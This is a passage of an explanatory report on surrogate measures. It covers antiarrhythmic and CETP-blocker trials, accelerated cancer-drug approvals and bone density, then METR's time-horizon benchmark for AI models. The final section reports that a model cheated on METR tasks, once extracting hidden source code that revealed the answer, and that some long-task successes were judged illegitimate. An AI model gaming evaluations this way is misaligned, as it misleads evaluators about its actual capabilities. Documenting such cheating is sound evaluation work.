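| Death from arrhythmia, or non-fatal cardiac arrest | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) | 3.6 |
| Death from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) | 2.5 |

The 95% confidence interval for the relative risk of death ran from 1.6 to 4.5, so chance was unlikely to explain the difference. In April 1989 the investigators stopped treatment with both drugs. The final count was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

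The run-in makes this result especially striking because doctors had seen the surrogate improve on a drug in every patient before randomisation, including those who then received placebo. The trial therefore compared responders who kept taking a drug with responders who had stopped. Premature beats vary from day to day, so a few patients may have improved by chance. But the run-in also excluded patients who didn't respond, which should have made the drugs look better than they would in ordinary practice.

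A doctor would have found it very hard to notice the harm without a trial. The final figures imply one extra death for every 21 patients treated for about ten months. A doctor with 20 such patients would have seen 1.7 deaths on average instead of 0.7, in a group where some deaths were expected. There was little other warning, because fainting, new heart attacks and non-fatal rhythm disturbances were about equally common in both groups. Echt and colleagues could not explain why the drugs killed people.

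According to Testing Treatments, a website about medical evidence, the drugs caused tens of thousands of premature deaths. Any such estimate has to extrapolate from the trial to ordinary practice. *Preliminary report* warns that nobody knew whether the results applied to other kinds of patients, such as those with the severe arrhythmias the FDA had approved the drugs to treat.

The problem might have been these two drugs rather than the idea of suppressing arrhythmias. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes how the investigators continued with moricizine and changed the entry rules to recruit people more likely to have serious arrhythmias. They stopped that part early as well, in August 1991, because of excess deaths. Older rhythm drugs have a similar record. Across six trials of quinidine, which treats a different arrhythmia, 50% of treated patients still had a normal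 rhythm after a year, compared with 25% of the others, but 2.9% of treated patients died, compared with 0.8% of the others. With lidocaine, the risk of a dangerous fast rhythm fell by a third, but the death rate rose by a third.

### Torcetrapib raised HDL and deaths

People with higher HDL cholesterol have less heart disease, which long suggested that raising HDL would protect against it. *Illuminating HDL* (Rader, 2007) traces one way of raising it to the discovery of people in Japan with extremely high HDL. They had a genetic deficiency of CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL and into other particles, including LDL, the "bad" cholesterol. A drug that blocks CETP should therefore raise HDL, and torcetrapib did so very effectively.

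The ILLUMINATE trial tested whether this prevented heart attacks and strokes in 15,067 people at high cardiovascular risk. All took atorvastatin, a standard cholesterol drug, and had brought their LDL below 100 mg/dl before randomisation. Half then took torcetrapib as well. *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) reports that after a year HDL had risen by 72.1% in the torcetrapib group and LDL had fallen by 24.9%, an excellent result by the usual markers.

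The investigators had planned to follow patients for an average of 4.5 years but stopped after a median of 550 days. Major cardiovascular events had occurred in 6.2% of the torcetrapib group and 5.0% of the control group, a hazard ratio of 1.25. The hazard ratio for death from any cause was 1.58, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.14 to 2.19.

Torcetrapib also had effects unrelated to cholesterol. Systolic blood pressure rose by 5.4 mm Hg in patients taking the drug, compared with 0.9 in the comparison group. The drug also raised levels of aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt and lose potassium. Rader attributes these effects to the molecule itself, since other CETP blockers don't raise blood pressure.

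The rise in blood pressure can't explain all of the harm. The relationship that Adler and colleagues found implies that the extra 4.5 mm Hg would raise strokes by about 13%, which is too little to explain a 25% increase in all major events. The American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010) describes a later analysis that weakens the explanation further. Among people on torcetrapib, 1.5% of those whose blood pressure rose by 2.5 mm Hg or less died, against 0.9% of those with larger rises. Deaths were more common among people who had lost more potassium, which is consistent with aldosterone playing a role. But nobody had a good explanation for why deaths from causes other than heart disease also doubled, from 20 to 40, including 9 from infection against none in the comparison group.

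Within the torcetrapib group, patients whose HDL rose more had fewer major cardiovascular events, even though the drug was raising the death rate. This association would have misled anyone who looked only at the treated patients. Those whose HDL rose more may have been healthier to begin with.

### What the later drugs added

After ILLUMINATE, either torcetrapib was a bad molecule aimed at a good target, or raising HDL by blocking CETP was a bad idea. Barter and colleagues could not rule out the second possibility. Rader thought it premature to give up on the class, and asked whether a "clean" CETP blocker without the effects on aldosterone would work. Three more companies ran large trials that helped answer the question:

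| Drug | Trial and year published | Patients | HDL | LDL | Rate of main outcome relative to control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib | ILLUMINATE, 2007 | 15,067 | +72% | −25% | 1.25 |
| Dalcetrapib | dal-OUTCOMES, 2012 | 15,871 | +31% to 40% | Little change | 1.04 (not significant) |
| Evacetrapib | ACCELERATE, 2017 | 12,092 | +133% | −31% | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Anacetrapib | REVEAL, 2017 | 30,449 | +104% | −18% (all non-HDL cholesterol) | 0.91 |

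Dalcetrapib is the most informative comparison because it raised HDL and barely changed LDL. It had no measurable effect on patients' outcomes, which suggests that raising HDL does little by itself. None of the later drugs repeated torcetrapib's harm, so that harm probably came from the molecule itself. The size of the HDL rise also doesn't predict the results across the table, since evacetrapib produced the largest rise and had no effect on the main outcome.

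Anacetrapib did help a little, and LDL offers a better explanation than HDL. In an interview by Campbell (2026), in *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray*, Ray, who has led several large lipid trials, gives a rule of thumb: lowering LDL by 38 mg/dl cuts cardiovascular risk by 22%. Anacetrapib lowered non-HDL cholesterol, which is mostly LDL, by about 17 mg/dl. If the rule applies proportionally, the expected reduction in risk is

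$$1 - 0.78^{17/38} \approx 0.105,$$

or about 10%, and the trial found 9%. The same sum gives an idea of how harmful torcetrapib's other effects were. Its LDL reduction, 22.4 mg/dl relative to the comparison group, should have cut events by about 14%. Events rose by 25% instead, so the other effects would have had to multiply the risk by $1.25/0.86 \approx 1.45$. This is only a rough figure, because the benefit of lower LDL takes time to build up and ILLUMINATE was short.

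Evacetrapib doesn't fit this account as well. It lowered LDL by 31%, which should have prevented some cardiovascular events. The trial lasted only a little over two years, which may have been too short to show a benefit. CETP blockers also reduce the cholesterol in LDL particles more than they reduce the number of particles, so the LDL figure may have exaggerated the improvement. Both explanations are plausible, but they were proposed after the result was known.

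In September 2026 the European Commission approved another CETP blocker, obicetrapib, as a treatment for high cholesterol. The company must still supply the final results of its outcome trial, PREVAIL, according to secwatch.observer's *European Commission approves obicetrapib (Ubeslo/Evlarco) for hypercholesterolaemia; first approval worldwide* (2026), an automated summary of a company filing. CETP blockers began as a way to raise HDL, but the case for obicetrapib depends on its effect on LDL.

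Thirty years ago, LDL itself had a poor reputation as a marker. Fleming and DeMets cite an analysis of 50 trials of diets and drugs that lowered total cholesterol by an average of 10%. Deaths from coronary disease fell by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and overall mortality rose by 1%. In a later trial, simvastatin, a statin like atorvastatin, lowered cholesterol by 25% and total deaths by 30%. Ray now counts five ways of lowering LDL that have reduced cardiovascular events. Because they work by different mechanisms, a shared side effect is unlikely to explain the benefit. Ray is therefore comfortable with enlicitide, a pill that US regulators approved in July 2026 before it had any outcome data. It blocks PCSK9, a protein that antibody drugs already target with proven benefit.

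That confidence has limits because success for one drug doesn't guarantee success for the next in the same class, as DeMets warns in *Role and Potential of Surrogate Outcomes*. Torcetrapib also lowered LDL, yet it raised deaths. Even after many trials have shown how a surrogate usually relates to patient outcomes, a new drug can have a side effect they didn't reveal.

### Where the link breaks

Fleming and DeMets distinguish four ways in which a surrogate can fail:

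- The surrogate goes along with the disease but isn't part of what causes the outcome, so changing it achieves nothing.
- The disease harms patients by several paths, and the treatment affects only the one that runs through the surrogate.
- The treatment helps by a path that the surrogate doesn't measure, so a useful treatment looks useless.
- The treatment has effects of its own, outside the disease process, which can cancel the benefit or outweigh it.

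They usually find unintended effects of the treatment the most plausible explanation, but they call their diagnoses speculative because researchers rarely understand all the mechanisms, even in retrospect.

CAST is mainly an example of drugs having effects besides their effect on the marker. If premature beats had merely been a sign of damage, suppressing them would have left the death rate unchanged. The death rate more than doubled, so the drugs must have done something else. Deaths among patients whose marker got worse can't easily explain the increase, because the trial admitted only patients whose marker had improved during the run-in. The trial can't show whether premature beats cause any deaths, because the harm from the drugs could have hidden a small benefit from suppressing them.

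Drugs for heart failure give further examples of harm that the surrogate didn't measure. Milrinone makes the heart contract more strongly, and patients who took it had hearts that pumped more blood and could exercise for longer. In a trial of 1,088 patients with severe heart failure, 29% of those on milrinone died, against 23% on placebo. Flosequinan also improved exercise tolerance but increased the risk of death by 43%, and the manufacturer withdrew it. Being able to exercise more is itself a benefit to patients, but nobody could weigh it sensibly without knowing the drugs' effect on survival.

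Torcetrapib combines two failures. Its effect on aldosterone was separate from its effect on HDL, and the dalcetrapib result suggests that HDL, at least in the form these drugs raise, was not on the causal path. ILLUMINATE could show only that the drug's combined effects were harmful.

Lipoprotein(a), or Lp(a), a particle that resembles LDL, is the clearest recent candidate for a surrogate that lies on one of several causal paths. Genetic evidence has long supported it as a cause of heart disease. In November 2026, however, researchers reported that pelacarsen, a drug that lowers Lp(a), had not significantly reduced cardiovascular events in a trial of 8,323 patients. Ray still regards Lp(a) as a cause, and suggests in the interview with Campbell that treatment may work only for people with even higher levels or with other risk factors out of control, or that it may have to last longer. People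 born with low Lp(a) have low levels all their lives, whereas the trial's patients already had heart disease when they started the drug. Any of these explanations could be right, but each would need support from another trial.

Interferon-gamma shows how a surrogate can miss a benefit. Children with chronic granulomatous disease get life-threatening infections because their immune cells engulf bacteria but can't kill them. Researchers expected interferon to restore this ability and first designed a trial just long enough to measure that in the laboratory, but then lengthened it to count infections. Serious infections fell by 70%, but the laboratory measures didn't detectably change. With the shorter trial, the researchers would probably have discarded an effective drug.

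A more accurate predictor doesn't necessarily solve these problems. Dean, Neufeld and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data*, ask when a change in the disease risk an AI model predicts from a patient's heart recordings can stand in for the effect of a treatment. One condition is that the way the treatment changes the outcome must show up in the recording. If a model had learned from untreated heart-attack survivors that fewer premature beats meant a lower risk, it might well have rated the CAST patients as safer once they were on the drugs, unless their recordings also contained signs of the harm and the model had learned to recognise them. Data without outcomes for treated patients can't establish that this condition holds. Dean and colleagues propose that, when there is doubt, researchers collect the true outcome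 for a small number of patients and use it to correct the model's estimate.

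## Cancer drugs approved on early measures

Doctors had prescribed rhythm drugs for years before CAST showed that suppressing extra beats did not save lives. The US accelerated approval pathway allows for this kind of mistake in advance. The FDA can approve a drug for a serious disease based on its effect on a surrogate that may turn out to be wrong. The company must then run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if that trial fails. Most of these approvals have been for cancer drugs, so oncology has the longest record of regulators acting on unproven surrogates and checking them later.

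### Three grades of surrogate

The FDA created the pathway in 1992 in response to the HIV/AIDS crisis. The law requires the surrogate to be "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit", according to *Project Confirm*, the FDA project that tracks the cancer approvals. Regulators also consider how severe and rare the disease is, and whether patients have other treatments.

The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Glossary* (2016) places this grade between two others. A *candidate* surrogate is one that researchers are still evaluating. A *reasonably likely* surrogate has a strong biological or epidemiological rationale, but too little clinical data to show that it predicts benefit. A company can use a *validated* surrogate, such as blood pressure, to win approval without further study of whether patients feel better or live longer.

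The usual surrogate in cancer is the response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrink substantially or disappear. Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, examined 102 accelerated approvals that later became regular ones. In 86, the original trial relied on the response rate, and 70 of the trials had no control group. The median trial had 143 patients. Tumours seldom shrink without treatment, so even a small trial without a control group can show that a drug attacks the cancer. It can't show whether the drug prolongs life, because nobody knows how long the same patients would have lived without it.

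### Bevacizumab in breast cancer

Bevacizumab, sold as Avastin, blocks a growth factor that tumours use to develop a blood supply. The FDA first approved it in 2004 for colorectal cancer. Its maker, Genentech, then sought approval for breast cancer that had spread, based on a trial called E2100 in which 722 women took the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel, either alone or with bevacizumab.

The main measure was progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies. Bevacizumab lengthened the median by 5.5 months and roughly halved the rate of progression or death. It did not significantly lengthen overall survival.

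The FDA's advisers voted 5 to 4 against approval in December 2007. They doubted that slower progression was worth much to patients who neither lived longer nor had fewer symptoms. They also had doubts about the trial. *Regulatory withdrawal of medicines marketed with uncertain benefits* (Vitry, Nguyen et al., 2015) reports that doctors and patients knew who was taking bevacizumab, which could have influenced judgments about whether a tumour had grown. An independent review of the scans confirmed that the drug slowed progression, but 34% of patients had been lost to follow-up. An earlier trial in previously treated women had found no effect on progression.

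The FDA approved the drug anyway in February 2008. The gain in progression-free survival was large, and the survival data made it unlikely that the drug was shortening lives. Genentech had to confirm the result with two more trials, AVADO and RIBBON-1, which were already in progress. Both combined bevacizumab with other chemotherapy drugs:

| Trial | Chemotherapy | Gain in median progression-free survival | Hazard ratio for progression or death | Hazard ratio for death (95% interval) |
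|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2100 | Paclitaxel | 5.5 months | 0.48 | 0.87 (0.72 to 1.05) |
| AVADO | Docetaxel | 0.9 months | 0.62 | 1.00 (0.76 to 1.32) |
| RIBBON-1 | Taxane or anthracycline | 1.2 months | 0.64 | 1.11 (0.86 to 1.43) |
| RIBBON-1 | Capecitabine | 2.9 months | 0.69 | 0.88 (0.69 to 1.13) |

Two things went wrong, and only one was a flaw in the surrogate. First, the effect on the surrogate was much smaller than it had looked. Richard Pazdur, who then ran the FDA's cancer drug office, gives a likely reason in a memo to colleagues, *Regulatory Decision to Withdraw Avastin (bevacizumab) First-line Metastatic Breast Cancer Indication* (2010). The investigators had stopped E2100 early, after 357 of the 546 planned events, because the results were so good. A trial stopped for that reason may have caught a "random high". The same selection for luck makes the top scorer on any noisy test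 look better than it is.

Supporters of bevacizumab had another explanation, that it worked especially well with paclitaxel. A later trial, MERiDiAN, tested that combination again. According to *Antiangiogenic therapy in breast cancer*, patients on both drugs went a median of 11.0 months without progression, much as in E2100, but those on paclitaxel alone went 8.8 months. The gain was 2.2 months, smaller than in E2100 mostly because the control group did better.

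The second problem is that slower progression did not clearly improve survival. Combining the four comparisons in the table, weighted by precision, gives a hazard ratio for death of about 0.94 (95% interval about 0.84 to 1.06). A small survival benefit is possible, but it would be far smaller than people might have expected from the original effect on progression.

Later treatment may have hidden some of the benefit. *Bevacizumab and Breast Cancer*, a meta-analysis of the same trials, reports that 40% of AVADO's patients received bevacizumab after their first treatment, which would make the groups more alike. This can't be the whole explanation, because E2100 did not allow patients to switch and also found no significant survival gain.

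Across the three trials, 37% of patients on bevacizumab had a severe, life-threatening or fatal adverse event, compared with 23% on chemotherapy alone. Genentech had no good evidence that the drug relieved symptoms or improved quality of life. Most of the women had few symptoms when they entered the trials, and the trials did not record symptoms caused by progression.

### Withdrawing an approval

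In July 2010 the advisers voted 12 to 1 to remove the breast cancer approval, and in December the FDA announced that it would. About 17,000 women were taking bevacizumab for breast cancer at the time. Genentech demanded a hearing, and the FDA received around 450 public submissions, mostly from people who wanted to keep the drug. Some survivors who testified called themselves "super-responders".

The women who testified that the drug had helped them may have been right, but a few women would have done unusually well on chemotherapy alone, and nobody had found a way to tell the two groups apart. The testimony was also selective. One member of a survivors' group said that women who had suffered terrible bleeding "don't come to testify."

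The panel at the hearing voted 6 to 0 for withdrawal, and the FDA revoked the approval in November 2011, almost four years after granting it. Experts outside the agency remained divided. A guideline committee of leading US cancer centres had voted 24 to 0 to keep recommending the drug with paclitaxel, because it delayed progression. Vitry and colleagues point out that nine of the committee's 27 members received financial support from Genentech. Even so, in one sample of 122 oncology practices, use for breast cancer had already fallen by 37% before the withdrawal process formally began.

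FDA commissioner Margaret Hamburg declined to say how large a gain in progression-free survival would have been enough, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet's *Avastin Decision Leaves Lingering Uncertainty As To Threshold Level*. Companies wanted a number, but a defensible one would have been a surrogate threshold effect, which the FDA could not have calculated without a reliable relationship between progression and survival in breast cancer.

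### How often later trials confirm a benefit

Bevacizumab was an early and unusually public withdrawal. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024), from the American Association for Cancer Research, describes a study of the wider record by Ian Liu, Edward Cliff and Aaron Kesselheim. Between 2013 and 2017 the FDA granted accelerated approval for 46 cancer uses, which gave each at least five years to produce a confirmatory result. (A drug can have several approved uses.) By the end of the study:

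- 43% had demonstrated a clinical benefit.
- 63% had become regular approvals.
- 22% were off the market for that use.
- 15% were still waiting for a result, after a median of 6.3 years.

The difference between the first two figures is about nine approvals that the FDA converted to regular approval without a demonstrated clinical benefit. This was possible because a confirmatory trial may itself use a surrogate. Of all 48 conversions in the wider study period, which ran to 2023, 40% were based on overall survival and 44% on progression-free survival. Most of the others were based on tumour shrinkage, and one was granted despite a negative confirmatory trial.

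Tibau and colleagues cover 166 uses approved over a longer period, from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024 the FDA had converted 102 to regular approval, while 30 had been withdrawn and 34 were unresolved. Only 34 of the 102 converted uses had shown a survival gain in the confirmatory trial. Quality of life improved in 14 of the 35 trials that reported it.

The other drugs may still have worked. A trial may be too small to detect a survival gain, or patients in the control group may switch to the drug, which makes a gain harder to detect. Some failures are also expected when regulators approve drugs on surrogates that are only "reasonably likely" to predict benefit, and regulators who never had to withdraw an approval would probably be rejecting useful drugs. These failures are less worrying than the number of drugs that have kept their approval without anyone learning whether they help patients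 live longer or better.

### How closely cancer surrogates track survival

Most of the surrogates are known to be weak predictors of survival, which makes a low rate of confirmed survival gains less surprising. The Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* cites a review of 15 studies in which the FDA had tested cancer surrogates, only one of which found a strong correlation with overall survival.

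Progression-free survival predicts overall survival well in advanced colorectal cancer but poorly in breast cancer, according to *Proxy Praxis*, a 2025 overview by the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Even in colorectal cancer, the link was much weaker in later trials, when patients had better treatments to move on to. So a regulator can't validate progression-free survival once for all cancers, and may have to validate it again as treatments improve.

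A surrogate that correlates only weakly with survival across trials can still support good decisions about very effective drugs. Imatinib transformed the treatment of chronic myeloid leukaemia, and its value was clear without a precise relationship between surrogate and survival. But when a drug's effect is modest, a surrogate that explains little of the variation in survival leaves it uncertain even whether the drug improves survival or worsens it.

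The problem extends beyond cancer. The Institute for Progress also cites a 2024 review of 37 surrogates that trials used for other chronic diseases. For 22 of them, the reviewers found no published meta-analysis of whether treatment effects on the surrogate predict effects on patients. Of the 15 that had one, three showed consistently strong associations.

### Bone density, a surrogate that passed

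The best recent example of successful validation comes from osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. Doctors have routinely measured bone mineral density since the 1980s, and people with low density have a higher risk of fracture. But in the 1990s, a trial of fluoride cast doubt on density as a surrogate for fractures. Fluoride made bones denser without reducing fractures, because it changed their chemistry and left them more brittle.

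In 2013 a group of academics started a project, SABRE, to test whether bone density was a good surrogate for fractures in trials of other drugs. SABRE pooled individual records from more than 150,000 participants in 50 randomised trials. At least one measure of density had a trial-level $R^2$ above 0.65 for both spine fractures and fractures elsewhere, according to an Institute for Progress case study. On December 19, 2025 the FDA qualified bone density as a surrogate for the main trials of osteoporosis drugs, and any company can now use it in those trials.

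A trial that counts fractures typically needs 10,000 to 16,000 people, takes three to five years, and costs more than $500 million. A trial that measures bone density instead may need only 500 to 1,000 people and less than 18 months.

A smaller trial is also less likely to detect rare harms. Merck's osteoporosis drug odanacatib met its efficacy targets in a programme with more than 16,000 women, but the company abandoned it after an analysis found a higher risk of stroke. A trial of 1,000 people might well have missed that risk. Bone density can replace fracture counts as a measure of efficacy, but it doesn't measure stroke risk, so a drug still needs separate safety data.

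The fluoride result also limits what the validation covers. The pooled trials are good evidence about drugs that slow the breakdown of bone or stimulate the growth of new bone, as modern osteoporosis drugs do. If a drug altered the bone material itself, it would again be unclear whether higher bone density meant fewer fractures.

The FDA has sometimes accepted a surrogate with much less data when the surrogate is very close to the disease, as with declining kidney function. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group notes that two blood pressure drugs, losartan and irbesartan, slowed this decline, and that longer follow-up found fewer cases of kidney failure. The biological argument is unusually strong here because continued decline leads to kidney failure.

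### The case for acting before validation

SABRE took 12 years, even though all the trials it needed had already measured bone density. Validating a new surrogate takes even longer, because someone has to run the trials first. Patients with advanced cancer can't wait that long. According to the FDA, accelerated approval has made important cancer drugs available a median of 3.1 years earlier. AI companies that set safety thresholds for automated research face a similar choice, because proof of whether a threshold was right may come only after harm has occurred.

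Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, estimated what patients gained from early access. They studied 90 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020, and the 178,708 people on Medicare, the US insurance programme for older adults, who took the drugs before the approvals were converted to regular approval or withdrawn. For each use, the researchers applied survival results from clinical trials to the number of patients treated.

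Early access added an estimated 76,164 years of life by the end of 2022, an average of about five months per patient, but three approvals for melanoma and lung cancer accounted for 68% of the total. The estimated gain was zero for 41 of the 90 uses and negative for four. Only 45% of patients took a drug for a use with a demonstrated survival benefit, and 17% took one for a use that later lost its approval.

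Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained. For breast cancer drugs, it spent $4.5 million per year of life gained. US analysts usually consider $100,000 to $150,000 good value.

The model counted no benefit for drugs without survival data, which probably understates the gains. When insurance claims did not show which of several similar uses a drug was prescribed for, the model assumed the one with the larger survival benefit, which may overstate the gains. Neither assumption is likely to change the basic pattern, in which a few very good drugs provide much of the pathway's benefit and many others contribute little.

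That pattern supports early approval only if regulators can sort the drugs reasonably quickly afterwards, and some evidence suggests they can. Tibau and colleagues found that drugs with a survival gain took a median of 2.2 years to reach regular approval, compared with 3.7 years for the rest, so a long delay is a mild warning sign. But slow confirmation means that more people take the weaker drugs. Among the breast cancer uses that Naci and colleagues studied, those without a survival benefit stayed in the early-access period for an average of 36.4 months, compared with 16.3 months for those with one.

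### How weak surrogates become entrenched

Early approval makes the confirmatory trial harder to run. Patients whose doctors can already prescribe the drug have little reason to join a trial in which they might get a placebo. Companies therefore often run the trial in a different group, such as people at an earlier stage of treatment. In the study by Liu, Cliff and Kesselheim, 62% of regular approvals were for a different use from the original one. Success in the new group doesn't settle whether the drug helped the patients it was first approved for.

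The statistician Ralph D'Agostino, who served on the advisory committee for bevacizumab, worried that if progression-free survival became the standard basis for approval, companies would have less reason to collect solid data on overall survival. That would make it harder to find out whether progression-free survival was a good surrogate.

Precedent adds to the problem. The FDA publishes a table of more than 200 surrogates that it has accepted or would accept, but the table doesn't include the strength of the evidence for each. The Federation of American Scientists argues that drug developers treat inclusion in the table as an endorsement. Its examples include eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy that the FDA approved in 2016 because it slightly raised levels of a muscle protein. The agency's scientific staff had opposed the approval. Three similar drugs then won approval on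 the same surrogate, although no completed study had confirmed that any of them helped patients.

### Reforms since 2022

In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to require that a confirmatory trial be underway before it grants accelerated approval, and revised the procedure for expedited withdrawal of approvals. There is some evidence that starting the trial early helps. Conversion to regular approval took a median of 2.8 years when the confirmatory trial was already running at the time of accelerated approval, compared with 5.6 years when it was not. Part of that difference may exist because companies start trials sooner for drugs they have more faith in, so a general requirement might not save as much time.

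The FDA set out its policy in *Accelerated Approval* (2024), which was still a draft in April 2026. A further draft in January 2025 defined when a confirmatory trial is "underway". The trial must have a target completion date, evidence of progress and have begun to enrol patients, according to Targeted Oncology's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on Confirmatory Trials for Accelerated Approvals*. Pazdur had already said at a conference that the FDA would not approve a drug that had proved safe and effective if its confirmatory trial was not underway, Pink Sheet reported.

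These changes address the speed of confirmation but do much less about the choice of surrogate, on which critics want different things. PhRMA, the drug industry's trade association, complained that companies can't tell in advance which surrogates the FDA will consider "reasonably likely" to work. The Federation of American Scientists wants the agency to publish its evidence for every surrogate in the table, review the list each year and drop those that fail. The Institute for Progress thinks the rigour is misplaced, because new surrogates such as bone density face years of scrutiny while the FDA rarely re-examines old ones. It wants more collective funding for validation.

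Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, goes furthest, urging the FDA to accept only surrogates validated by evidence published in a peer-reviewed journal. If the agency read "validated" strictly, this could abolish the middle grade. The rule would have kept bevacizumab out of breast cancer treatment in 2008, but it might also have delayed the few drugs that produced most of the pathway's benefit.

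## Time horizon: how long a task a model can complete

Cancer regulators can eventually check a surrogate against deaths, but the indicators of automated AI research have no comparable record of validation. Of these indicators, forecasters most often extrapolate the *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, introduced the measure in March 2025.

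### From task times to a horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks, currently the 228 that its *Time Horizon 1.1* introduced in January 2026. Sixty-six are short tasks, some of which take a person only seconds, and 157 come from HCAST, a collection that mostly covers software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The other five are from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering problems where the aim is to get a result as high as possible. All the tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a score that a computer can calculate.

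The next step is to find out how long people take. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organization pays professionals with about five years of relevant experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, it counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable human time, it uses an expert's estimate.

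The model then attempts each task several times, and each attempt passes or fails. Longer tasks are usually harder, so METR fits a falling curve to the results. If $t$ is the length of a task, the probability of success is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

Here $h$ and $\beta$ are the values that best fit the model's passes and failures. The probability of success is one half when $t = h$, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. The slope $\beta$ determines how quickly this probability falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is $h \times (1/4)^{1/\beta}$.

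Suppose a model has a 50% horizon $h$ of two hours and a slope $\beta$ of 1. The curve predicts success on 80% of attempts at half-hour tasks, 50% at two-hour tasks and 20% at eight-hour tasks. With a shallower slope of 0.6, the 50% horizon is still two hours, but the 80% horizon drops from 30 minutes to 12. Real curves can be about that shallow. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes.

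A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks between 90 minutes and three hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

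### The newest reading and the end of the scale

METR's newest published estimate, from June 2026, is for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and it depends almost entirely on how one counts cheating. METR (2026) caught this model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with its standard setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. There are three ways to treat such attempts:

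| Cheating attempts counted as | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Cheating has been detected in more than one model. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR found in May that reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate.

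The long-run trend is steadier than any single measurement. From 2019 to late 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every 196 days. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 131 days (95% interval 107 to 161), and for those released since 2024 it was 89 days. The horizon grows less than fourfold a year at the slowest of these rates and about seventeenfold at the fastest.

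Some of this apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. When METR expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and one GPT-4 version's fell by 57%. These changes shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

The bigger problem is that models are approaching the limit of what the tasks can measure. Only 31 tasks take eight hours or more, METR has human completion times for five of those, and no task is longer than 30 hours. METR now marks any time horizon above 16 hours as unreliable. A February 2026 progress report from METR (2026) already described the expanded task set as "now nearly saturated".

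Estimates of the longest time horizons depend on details that ought to matter little. In a March analysis, METR (2026) recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon after changing every failure on a task under 15 minutes to a success. The estimate fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only improved the model's results, because the best-fitting curve became steeper and crossed 50% success at a shorter task length.

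A handful of tasks can have a similar effect. Leaving out METR's public tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, and almost all of that drop came from removing the RE-Bench tasks. Opus 4.5 scored 50% or less on four of the five RE-Bench tasks, while Opus 4.6 scored between 86% and 100% on those four. Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised the RE-Bench tasks.

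The human times are noisy too. METR calculates that 80% of individual times fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest listed times are more likely to have been overestimated. Correcting for this might lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, but METR stresses that the correction is very uncertain.

### The claimed link to automated research

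METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* argues that the horizon matters because, if recent trends hold, AI agents may in under a decade match human researchers on difficult projects that take months. Some economic models predict that automated research could then compress many years of progress into months. A January 2026 note by one of the original paper's main authors, published by METR (2026), is more specific about the timing, estimating that on the long-run trend the horizon will reach a month of work (167 hours) in 2030.

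The time horizon is direct evidence for only the first of this argument's two steps. A model that can finish month-long tasks of the kind METR sets might not be able to do month-long research. Even if it can, the pace of the field also depends on other things, such as computing power for experiments.

Many people still rely on the measure. METR cited a horizon of 162 minutes (range 75 to 350) when it judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max posed little risk through automated AI R&D. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe coding progress by task length in the *International AI Safety Report*, which advises governments. They report that agents could reliably complete some tasks of about 30 minutes, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, calls METR's chart a key reference for that report. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes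 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which considered it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four differently shaped growth curves to METR's results and finds that all match equally well, but their forecasts differ. If growth stays exponential, the horizon passes 125 years of human work between mid-2031 and late 2033. If growth is itself speeding up, the range begins in mid-2028. The AI Futures Project's model is even more sensitive to how growth is assumed to speed up. According to METR's January note, changing one setting can move the model's forecast for a fully automated coder anywhere from 2028 to 2050.

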